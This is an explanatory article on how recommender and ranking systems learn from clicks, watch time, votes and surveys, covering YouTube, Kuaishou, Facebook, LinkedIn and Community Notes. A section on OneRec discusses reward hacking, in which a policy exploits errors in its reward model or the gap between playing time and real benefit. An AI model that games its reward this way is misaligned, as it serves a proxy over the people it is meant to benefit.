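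A second experiment tested whether students clicked Google's first result simply because it was the best one. The researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others, while independent judges assessed how relevant each result looked. In the swapped group, the judges preferred the second result in 36 cases. Students clicked only the first result in 10 of these and only the second in 7. They seemed to trust Google's ranking even when the result below looked more relevant.

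The students did still notice quality. With the list reversed, their average click moved down from about the third result to the fourth, and they clicked less often overall. Each group had only five or six usable recordings, so the experiment is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a result is good, but fairly good evidence that it is better than one the user skipped. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, they have probably seen and rejected the second and fourth. The third is therefore probably better than the second, and the fifth better than both the second and the fourth. Preferences inferred this way matched a judge's 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

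Those judges saw only the short summaries on the results page. In the second experiment, judges assessed the web pages themselves, and agreement was 78%. Whether people click on a result depends on what they expect it to contain, so a misleading headline can attract many clicks. This problem later led video services to survey their viewers.

Inferring preferences from skipped results also introduces bias. A result counts as skipped only if the user clicks one below it, so every inferred preference contradicts the existing order. A system that learns only from these preferences tends to reverse its ranking.

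### Correcting for position

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, found a way to correct the clicks themselves. Their simplest model assumes that people click a result whenever they have examined it and find it relevant, and never otherwise:

chance of a click = chance that the user examines it × chance that the user finds it relevant

Dividing the click rate by the chance of examination therefore gives the result's real appeal. Say a search engine shows result A 1,000 times at a rank that users examine 80% of the time, and gets 100 clicks. It shows result B 1,000 times at a rank that users examine 20% of the time, and gets 40 clicks. A seems far better, with a click rate of 10% against 4%. The correction reverses this:

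A: 100 ÷ (1,000 × 0.8) = 12.5%

B: 40 ÷ (1,000 × 0.2) = 20%

Each click on A counts as 1.25 clicks and each click on B counts as 5. This is *inverse-propensity weighting*, the same correction that Christakopoulou and colleagues applied to survey answers. The propensity is the probability that the system observes the user's judgement.

The result depends heavily on the examination rates. If users actually examined B's rank 40% of the time, B's appeal would be only 10%, and A would be better. B's estimate is also less certain, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points compared with just over 1 for A, because each of B's clicks gets a larger weight.

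A search engine can measure these rates without eye trackers by moving results between ranks at random. If the same results get 8 clicks per 100 showings in first place and 2 in fifth, then under the model, users examine fifth place a quarter as often as first. Such ratios are enough for ranking, since multiplying every rate by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Joachims and colleagues needed only a small pilot experiment of this kind, and their method substantially improved a working search engine's results.

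Moving results between ranks measures clicks rather than where users look, so it also captures some of the users' trust in high ranks. But if that trust makes users click irrelevant results, dividing by one rate per rank won't remove those clicks.

### LinUCB on the Yahoo front page

Reweighting makes better use of the clicks a site already has. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo's front page, chooses what to show partly to learn from the response. This matters for news because articles soon go out of date and many visitors are new.

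Yahoo's editors maintained a pool of articles, and the algorithm had to pick one for the main position. Li and colleagues summarised what Yahoo knew about each visitor, such as age, location and past reading, as a list of six numbers, *x*. Five of the numbers measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was always 1. For every article, the algorithm keeps a table **A**, which records what kinds of visitors have seen the article, and a list **b**, which records what kinds have clicked it. At first, **A** has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and **b** is all zeros. Each visit then has four steps:

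1. For each article, calculate the weights θ = **A**⁻¹**b**, and multiply them by the visitor's numbers to predict the chance of a click, xᵀθ.
2. Add the uncertainty bonus, α√(xᵀ**A**⁻¹x).
3. Show the article with the highest total.
4. Update that article's records by adding xxᵀ to **A** and, if the visitor clicked, adding x to **b**.

The arithmetic is easy to follow if *x* contains only the constant 1, so that all visitors look alike. **A** is then the number of showings plus one, **b** is the number of clicks, and the total becomes

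clicks ÷ (showings + 1) + α ÷ √(showings + 1)

With α set to 1, an article with 10 clicks from 99 showings scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A newer article with 1 click from 24 showings scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so the algorithm shows the newer article despite its lower click rate. If the next ten visitors don't click on it, its score drops just below 0.20 and the algorithm switches back to the older one.

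With the full list of numbers, the bonus also depends on the visitor. An article that thousands of sports fans have seen can still have a large bonus for a visitor from a group that has hardly seen it.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying old traffic. During one week in May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles on a sample of visits, producing about 36 million events. The researchers went through these in order. Whenever the algorithm picked the article Yahoo had shown, they counted the outcome and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the event, because they couldn't know how the visitor would have reacted to the algorithm's choice. With a pool of 20 articles, this would keep about one event in 20. The remaining events are a fair sample because Yahoo had chosen at random, provided that one visitor's behaviour doesn't depend on what earlier visitors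 did. The researchers also kept position bias out of the comparison by counting only clicks on the main story.

LinUCB gained 12.5% over the plain bandit, which ignored who the visitor was. Most of that gain came from using information about the visitor, since a learner that had the same information but explored at random gained 10.8%. LinUCB's exploration bonus mattered much more when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the events, LinUCB gained 12% over the plain bandit, while the learner that explored at random gained 2.3%. A version of LinUCB that also applied what it learned from one article to others gained 20%. Helpfulness votes are so rare that a system learning from them will usually be short of data too.

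### Testing a new policy on old logs

Few sites want to show random items to millions of people just to have good test data. Inverse-propensity weighting can also estimate how well a new policy would do from the logs of an ordinary one, as long as the old policy involved some chance and the site recorded the probabilities. For each event in the log, the analyst multiplies the reward by

probability that the new policy takes this action ÷ probability that the old policy took it

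and then averages the results over all events.

Imagine a news site whose policy shows a football article to 90% of football fans and 10% of other visitors. In 1,000 visits, half of them by fans, 450 fans see the article and 180 click it, while 50 other visitors see it and 2 click it. The site is considering a new policy that shows the article to everyone. In the log, 182 of the 500 people who saw it clicked, which suggests a click rate of 36%. The weighted estimate is much lower:

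(180 ÷ 0.9 + 2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 22%

This is correct because 40% of fans and 4% of other visitors click, and the two groups are the same size. The raw figure is too high because the old policy showed the article mostly to people who would like it.

If the old policy showed football only to fans, the second term disappears and the estimate becomes 20%, as if no other visitor would ever click. The error is small if 4% of the others would click, but if half of them would, the true figure is 45%. The log would be the same in both cases, so more data from the old policy would not correct the estimate. The proof by Joachims and colleagues therefore requires users to have some chance of seeing every relevant result.

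Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the old policy showed football to one in 500 of the other visitors, a single click from that group would count as 500 clicks and raise the estimate by 50 percentage points.

### From clicks to votes

Much of this also works for helpfulness votes. A site controls where each review appears, so it can randomise positions, record the probabilities and correct for unequal exposure. A "no" vote is also a clearer signal than a missing click, which may only mean that the user didn't look. Researchers outside the company can't see what voters looked at. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), a study of the Stack Exchange forums, therefore had to assume that voters saw the answers in the default order.

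The bigger difference is that answering is itself a choice. People click a search result because they want to read the page. A shopper who has read a helpful review has already got what they wanted and gains nothing by voting. The chance of a yes therefore has three parts:

chance of a yes = chance of reading the review × chance of finding it helpful × chance of voting after finding it helpful

Randomising positions helps with the first part but can't separate the other two. If 1,000 people read a review and 20 vote yes, it may have helped 500 people, of whom 4% voted, or 200 people, of whom 10% voted. As in the two-card example, weighting can't determine which is true, because whether people vote depends partly on their opinion of the review, and the site has a record of that opinion only if they vote.

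Voters also influence one another. Amazon displayed the existing votes above each review, whereas people choosing a search result usually can't see how many others have clicked it. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) presents a correction for this influence that estimates how likely a positive vote would be at each rank if the earlier votes had been evenly split. The model by Lee and colleagues similarly separates quality from the effect of earlier votes, but everyone in it either votes or writes a review, so it leaves out the great majority, who only read.

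The ranking can also change how people vote. Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims (2014), in *Was this review helpful to you?*, found that Amazon's voters did not judge each review independently. Some voted strategically, to move a review they thought was misplaced. This undermines the use of old logs, because the weighting is valid only if people would react to an item the same way whichever policy had chosen it. If a new policy moves an underrated review to the top, the people who were voting yes to push it up may stop voting, and its rate of yes votes would fall even though the review was as helpful as before.

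## 2012 to 2026: satisfaction surveys in video feeds and notifications

In the early 2010s, YouTube's recommendations still maximised clicks, although misleading headlines are as much a problem for video services as for search engines. YouTube then switched to maximising watch time, and later began asking viewers how satisfied they were. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, now also trains its ranking on viewers' answers.

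### From clicks to valued watch time

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. At the time, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team cared most about views and had set its machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views rose quickly, but many users were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

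In 2012, YouTube acknowledged that this approach had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with revealing thumbnails, even if viewers soon abandoned them. The Next Web (2012) reported that the company changed its suggested videos in March and its search results in October. The new goal was to increase the time a viewer would spend on the next video and the ones after it.

Suppose YouTube shows each of two video thumbnails to 1,000 people. The first gets 200 clicks, and viewers watch for 30 seconds on average, a total of 100 minutes. The second gets 80 clicks, and viewers watch for six minutes on average, a total of 480 minutes. The second video ranks lower by clicks but higher by watch time.

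YouTube reported that views fell by 20% as soon as it began using watch time in its recommendations. The company accepted the loss because it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. Longer viewing also brought in more advertising revenue, so YouTube had a reason to prefer watch time whether or not it reflected happiness.

YouTube later conceded that not all watch time is equally valuable. A post on its blog contrasts staying up late watching random videos with learning a language or a recipe. The company therefore started asking viewers to rate videos in surveys to measure "valued watchtime", the time they consider well spent.

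Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. That could be true even if YouTube's ranking formula includes survey answers, because the formula could give them little weight. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see YouTube's weights.

### Training a policy on its own successes

LinUCB kept a separate record for every article, which is practical for a pool of 20 articles but not for millions of videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a different approach at YouTube. They used REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method from 1992, which adjusts the policy directly to make well-rewarded choices more likely. Training repeats four steps:

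1. The model summarises the user's history and current context as a list of numbers, and uses it to give every video a score.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and picks a video at random according to them.
3. It receives a reward based on what the user does next. At YouTube this covered the following 4 to 10 hours, and a video that nobody clicked earned nothing.
4. It adjusts its weights to make the chosen video more likely in that situation. The larger the reward, the larger the adjustment.

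In the simplest case, where each video has one adjustable score, the fourth step is

change in the chosen video's score = step size × reward × (1 − its probability)

and every other video's score falls by step size × reward × its own probability.

Suppose a model shows video A or video B, each with a probability of 50%, and the step size is 0.1. If it shows A and receives a reward of 4, A's score rises by 0.2 and B's falls by 0.2, which raises A's probability to 60%. If it shows B and receives a reward of 1, B's probability rises to only 52.5%. Showing either video raises its probability, but A's rises more, so over many rounds the model comes to show A more often than B.

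This relies on the model choosing the videos it learns from. If an older policy had shown B ten times as often as A, B would get ten small increases for each large one that A got, and could end up with the higher probability. YouTube had this problem because it trained on logs from earlier versions of the model and from other recommenders. Chen and colleagues therefore used inverse-propensity weighting, which multiplies each adjustment by the same ratio of new to old probabilities used in tests on old logs. YouTube had no record of the old probabilities, so the model learned to estimate them from the logs.

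A simulation with ten items, worth 1 to 10 points, shows how much the correction can matter. The old policy picked the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often it appears in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a mound over the middle items. This policy picks the best item 4.5% of the time and earns 5.5 points on average, the same as choosing at random. With the correction, the policy learns to pick the best item every time.

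Very small probabilities again produce huge weights, which make training unstable, so YouTube capped the weights at about 20. When the researchers raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

For the same reason, Chen and colleagues corrected only for the choice in question. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later choices in the user's visit, and five ratios of 3 already give a weight of 243. Leaving them out biases the result slightly but makes it much steadier. Researchers are still working on this trade-off, for example in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026).

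### Filling a page

YouTube shows many videos at once, which creates another problem. A policy trained to make one good choice puts nearly all its probability on the single best video and stops distinguishing the second best from the rest. Chen and colleagues changed the goal to getting a good video somewhere among K picks. This multiplies each adjustment by

K × (1 − p)^(K − 1)

where p is the video's current probability. With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1%, about 3 at 10%, and almost zero at 50%. Training therefore pushes a good video up quickly until it is almost certain to appear on the page, and then leaves room for others. In a simulation with two picks and items worth 10, 9 and eight times 1, the ordinary correction put all the probability on the first item. The new one split it roughly 60 to 40 between the first two.

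Chen and colleagues then ran A/B tests on YouTube. The ordinary correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most popular videos. It did not detectably change viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The correction for a full page raised viewing time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. Each test started from the system the previous one had improved, so the gains can't simply be added together.

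These are useful gains for a mature product with an enormous audience, and the experiments show that policy-gradient training works at that scale. They are weaker evidence about satisfaction. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, but more videos in the same amount of time also means less time per video, which Goodrow's team had seen when frustrated users switched from video to video. Viewing data alone can't show which explanation is right.

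### Predicting the missing answers

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) added survey answers to the training of a reinforcement learning recommender. The surveys ran on a large, unnamed commercial platform and asked users to rate, on a scale of one to five, an item they had recently watched or read.

They first checked that the ratings contained information that behaviour didn't. In more than two million rated interactions, people tended to finish more of the items they rated highly, but people who had finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings.

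Ratings were scarce here too, with thousands of behavioural signals for each rating, so adding them directly to the reward would have made almost no difference. Christakopoulou and colleagues instead trained a network to predict whether a user would have given each item they had consumed four or five stars.

The prediction network and the policy shared one summary of the user's history. The plentiful behavioural data shaped this summary, and the researchers stopped the survey answers from changing it. The policy learned from engagement alone until the predictions were good enough to use.

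Most of the ratings were high, so a network trained without correcting for this could have predicted high ratings for everything. The researchers gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real mix of high and low ratings among people who answered. Google's earlier study had found that satisfied users reply more often, so these predictions probably overstate how satisfied the majority who didn't answer were.

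In tests of different inputs, time spent on an item predicted the rating less well than the item's identity did. A summary of the user's history and context alone did as well as all the information about the item combined, possibly because some people rate almost everything highly. Knowing this about a user makes predictions more accurate but doesn't help to choose between two items for that user. Using both user and item information worked best.

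The prediction then entered the reward as a multiplier:

reward = engagement × predicted probability of satisfaction, if that probability is above 0.75

reward = 0 otherwise

If engagement is measured in minutes watched, ten minutes with a predicted probability of 0.9 score 9 points, while twelve minutes with a probability of 0.7 fall below the cut-off and score nothing. Without the cut-off, the twelve minutes would score 8.4 points, nearly as much as the ten. In the live tests, multiplying reduced unsatisfying engagement with or without the cut-off, but it significantly increased satisfying engagement only with the cut-off.

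The formula still favours items that take up a lot of time. Twenty minutes at 0.8 score 16 points, far more than the ten minutes at 0.9. Predicted satisfaction mainly determines which items qualify, and engagement determines much of their order.

Christakopoulou and colleagues compared this reward with an engagement-only reward for more than a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
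| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The two engagement measures combine behaviour with predicted ratings. A separate model predicted the ratings, which guards against the policy exploiting errors in its own reward model. But both models were trained on survey answers, so they could have the same bias if some users were more likely to reply. Likes, dislikes and dismissals all improved, and these are stronger evidence because neither the reward nor its prediction network used them.

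The effects are small. If 10% of answers had been one or two stars, a fall of 1.89% would bring the share down to 9.8%. The experiment changed only one of several components that propose items, and a separate ranking model made the final selection, so a reward used throughout the system might have a larger effect. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the same live figures and adds no second test.

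Another response to scarce survey answers is to estimate satisfaction from customers' behaviour. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studied an electronics shop where pop-up surveys covered 0.7% of customers' journeys through the site. It used reinforcement learning to estimate from each click how close a customer was to a purchase, and treated a rising estimate as a good experience. This method covers every customer, and its estimates matched real survey answers reasonably well. But it would count a visit as bad if a customer discovered that a laptop was unsuitable and left, even though the site had served that customer well.

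Predicting satisfaction from behaviour has since spread to AI-written answers in search. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) trains a model to predict satisfaction with these answers, using interaction logs and explicit scores from a user study and from a search company's users.

### Kuaishou's questionnaire

A separate prediction model can become outdated when users' tastes change. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for Kuaishou's ranking model to learn from each survey answer as it arrives.

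Kuaishou's app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those times, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

With so few answers, ordinary training would drown them in behavioural data. Li and colleagues gave the answers their own route through the model, in three parts:

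- The main model learns from behaviour. It compares pairs of videos and learns to give a higher score to the one that got the better response, such as a longer view.
- A small set of extra weights and a separate questionnaire network learn only from the answers. They learn to score videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't. The main model can use what the extra weights produce, but behavioural data can't change them.
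- A third training signal carries the answers into the main model. It takes a satisfying and a dissatisfying video and pushes the main model to widen the gap between their scores.

The third part adapts *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. DPO normally compares the model in training with a frozen earlier copy to stop it from drifting too far. On a video service the frozen copy would soon be out of date, so Li and colleagues replaced it with the questionnaire network, which keeps learning.

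Only the main model ranks videos for users. Giving more weight to the third signal improved the ranking up to a point, but too much weight made it worse because the model then used too little of what it had learned from behaviour.

The researchers also rebuilt Christakopoulou's prediction network on Kuaishou's data for comparison. In tests on past survey answers, the new method put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time in one part of the service and 51.1% in another, compared with 44.6% and 44.9% for the older network.

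A seven-day A/B test on about 5% of traffic followed. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the service and 0.53% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and people forwarded about 2% more videos. A measure of how many days people returned within a week rose by only 0.04%.

Satisfaction and watch time rose together, which is encouraging, but the test therefore didn't show what happens when they conflict. A service willing to lose watch time to satisfy its viewers might get different results from one that isn't. A week is also too short to find out whether people later regretted the time they spent.

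Li and colleagues deliberately ask about the immediate experience of a video, not the viewer's long-term interests or values. They measure apparent helpfulness, in the terms of the morning card. To support the questionnaire's validity, they show that satisfied viewers also watch and interact more than usual. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but if the two agreed completely, the questionnaire would add no information.

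### Do direct signals prevent reward hacking?

Five months earlier, Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) had argued for using what people do with a video directly as the reward. OneRec works somewhat like a language model, but it generates codes that identify the next video to show. In its first version, a reward model scored videos that OneRec generated for a sample of 1% of users. The report objects that generating and scoring extra videos takes a lot of compute, and that the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

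The second version learns from videos that people have seen. Its reward, which the report calls "user feedback", consists mostly of playing time adjusted for the length of the video and contains no survey answers. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is longer than they watched 80% of the videos of similar length in their history, the video scores 0.8. Videos with scores in the top quarter of each batch count as +1, videos that get an explicit negative reaction such as a "dislike" count as −1, and the system ignores the rest.

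Kuaishou tested both rewards in the new system against the first version of OneRec. On its main app, the results were:

| Measure | Reward model | Direct signals |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

Direct signals did slightly better on time, and the reward model did far better on everything else. The report attributes this to the reward model combining several goals, whereas the direct signals came mainly from playing time. Because each reward improved what it measured, and the two measured different things, the test can't show whether a learned reward is better or worse than a direct one.

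The report also contains no test of its claim that direct signals reduce reward hacking. The researchers would need to show that the reward model's scores rose while an independent measure, such as a satisfaction survey, stayed flat or fell, and that this happened less with direct signals.

The claim is partly right in principle, since a policy can't exploit a reward model's errors if there is no reward model. But it can still exploit the difference between playing time and benefit. A clip that holds back a promised surprise until the last second will get a high score from real viewers without any prediction error, and very few of them will press "dislike".

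In an earlier experiment in the report, the system learned from playing time and dislikes on videos that Kuaishou's older recommender had chosen. Watch time on the main app rose by 1.1%, but comments fell by 5.0% and forwards by 2.2%, which suggests that the signal is narrow. All three rose once the training data also included videos that OneRec itself had chosen, so the source of the data mattered as well as the reward.

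Kuaishou also ran a test in which the new version handled every request from a small group of users. Likes rose by 15% on the main app, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% there and by 37% on the app's lighter version. The test compared two complete systems, so the reward may not have caused these changes, although a policy that learns from playing time gets no evidence about videos that nobody has watched.

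### Send now or wait

A video feed mainly has to choose what to show, but a notification system must also choose whether to send anything. Facebook and LinkedIn both used reinforcement learning to decide when to send a notification, and so learned from data some of the penalties that the designers of Priorities had set by hand.

Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) described Facebook's notification system in *Horizon*. The state describes the person and the waiting notification. The two actions are to send the notification or drop it. The reward is based on the person's later interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

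Facebook's earlier models had predicted whether someone would click on a notification or interact after it, without accounting for what the person would have done anyway. For example, someone might have a 60% chance of opening the app today with a notification and a 55% chance without one. A model that predicts the response to a notification would predict 60%, although the notification adds only 5 percentage points.

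Facebook instead used *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run value of each action:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action in the next situation

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Facebook's system sends the notification if the value of sending it exceeds the value of dropping it by more than a threshold. The engineers had the threshold adjust automatically to keep the number of notifications close to what the previous system had sent.

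Like the morning card, a notification can irritate someone into switching off all notifications. Long-run values can capture this delayed harm, but it is easy to miss in practice. If only one notification in 500 has this effect, the system needs a great deal of data to detect it. Most of the damage also disappears from the calculation if γ is 0.9 per day, because a visit 30 days from now then counts for only 4% of a visit today.

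Gauci and colleagues reported significant improvements in activity and meaningful interactions for some types of notification. This is evidence that the method increased what Facebook rewarded. But activity on Facebook is a weak measure of whether a notification was worth the interruption, and the reward did not involve asking users whether it was.

Facebook's system kept trying different actions on users as it learned. LinkedIn relied more on *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on existing records before the policy sends any notifications. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) explains why. As with the morning cards, it is often impossible to tell which notification drove someone away. Offline training and testing also let engineers reject bad policies before they annoy anyone.

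The policy may wrongly favour actions that are rare in the records. If LinkedIn had sent only five notifications at three in the morning and four happened to get a response, Q-learning might assign a very high value to sending at that hour. Nothing would correct the error until the policy went live. In a related LinkedIn paper, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such rare actions. LinkedIn deployed policies from this work after live tests. The main aim was again to increase engagement.

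### What Twitter users said they wanted

None of these companies ranked purely by what users said they wanted. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues explored what would happen if a platform did. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected tweets from two versions of each person's timeline. Twitter's algorithm chose the tweets in one version largely by predicted engagement, and the other showed the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

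Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where people often respond to things they would rather not see.

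The researchers then re-ranked the collected tweets according to each person's stated preferences. The resulting timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. However, people tended to say they wanted tweets from their own side, so the new ranking also risked showing them fewer opposing views and leaving them less well informed about the other side.

The study re-ranked about 20 tweets per person, and nobody used the new timeline, so it can't show whether people would have been happier with it after a month, or whether their answers would have changed once they knew the answers controlled what they saw. It does show that replacing clicks with honest answers doesn't remove the preference for agreement that researchers had already found in Amazon's helpfulness votes.

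## 2021 to 2026: notes shown only when opposing readers find them helpful

Some platforms try to discount this preference for agreement. In January 2021 Twitter (now X) launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Their ratings determine which notes the public sees under the post. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced or tested similar systems.

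### Agreement between opponents

Birdwatch's first scoring method sometimes favoured misleading notes. Poynter (2021) described one that linked to a Time article containing words such as "cabal" and "conspiracy", but left out that the article was about efforts to protect the election. The note had the highest helpfulness score of any on its tweet.

When Twitter made helpful notes visible to everyone in the United States in 2022, it explained the stricter rule it was now using. A note appears only if people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the model behind this rule:

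predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily people approve of notes in general, and leniency reflects how readily this rater does. The last term covers approval that depends on viewpoint. The remaining term is the note's general helpfulness, and X shows the note if that score passes a threshold.

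The model infers raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any data on their politics. On X, the inferred viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right.

In an invented example, 100 people rate each of two notes. The overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
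| Raters on the left | 80, average 1.0 | 50, average 0.7 |
| Raters on the right | 20, average 0 | 50, average 0.7 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| General helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last two rows follow from the formula. For note A, the formula must give 1.0 for the left (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 for the right (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5), and no other pair of values fits both. Twitter originally set the threshold at 0.40, so note B passes and note A does not, although A has the higher average.

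The real calculation also pulls every note's score towards zero. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, because they have less data to offset the pull. Suppose the pull is as strong as two extra ratings that match the overall mean. Note B would score 0.5 × 5/7 = 0.36 with five ratings and stay hidden, but with ten it would score 0.5 × 10/12 = 0.42 and appear. In practice, a note on X needs about ten ratings before the public can see it.

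### Accurate, but often late or never shown

The notes that appear are mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X, but other researchers did the 2024 study.

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test and got a less favourable result. It used a language model to check the sources of 634 health notes that X's raters had found helpful. About 11% of the notes cited irrelevant evidence, and another 14% misrepresented relevant evidence. One note responded to a false claim about vaccines and heart disease by linking to a page that didn't mention vaccines.

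The two results are compatible, because a note can be true and badly sourced. Requiring agreement between opposing raters did not filter out the errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour, but they did not test this by varying the notes' fluency. Raters may instead not have opened the links.

Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, followed 40,074 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that got a visible note with a mix of posts that didn't, weighted to match how the post had spread before the note appeared. Visible notes reduced further reposts by 46% and further views by 14%.

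Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only 11%. The two repost figures imply that about three quarters of reposts had already happened when the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found a larger average reduction in spread, 62%. It also found that the odds of authors deleting their posts roughly doubled. Chuai and colleagues also warned that notes may come too late for the most viral stage.

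In Wu and colleagues' larger collection of 30,791 health notes, the first note came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict came a median of 7.2 hours after that note. Verdicts appear to be only slightly faster in more recent data. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 423,915 notes on all subjects from September 2025 to March 2026 and found a median of about six hours from note to verdict.

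Most notes never get a verdict. The R Street Institute found that the public saw only 8.9% of human-written notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that 88.5% of notes remained in the category "needs more ratings". This category includes notes that few people have rated and notes that have plenty of support, but only from one side.

Many notes receive few ratings, which is another form of nonresponse. Among notes without a verdict in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. The R Street Institute estimated that if volunteers rated 7,040 neglected AI-written notes, about 6,200 would become visible. It assumed that each AI writer's neglected notes would become visible as often as its judged notes had, which is probably too optimistic. Miller and colleagues note that volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, so the neglected notes may be worse on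 average.

*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the rule can also suppress fact-checks of politically sensitive claims, even when the evidence is clear. If one camp rejects an accurate correction, the model attributes the other camp's approval to partisanship.

Organised groups may exploit the rating system. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status within about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

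### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025 X began accepting notes from AI programs, both its own and those run by outside developers. The programs can propose notes, but human volunteers still rate them. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI-written notes became visible, about twice the rate for human-written notes. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the AI programs choose from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write notes on any post.

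Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Of the human notes, 18.0% became visible, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. But people had often written first, and their notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

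Left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters praised sources and neutral language more often in the AI's notes than in human ones.

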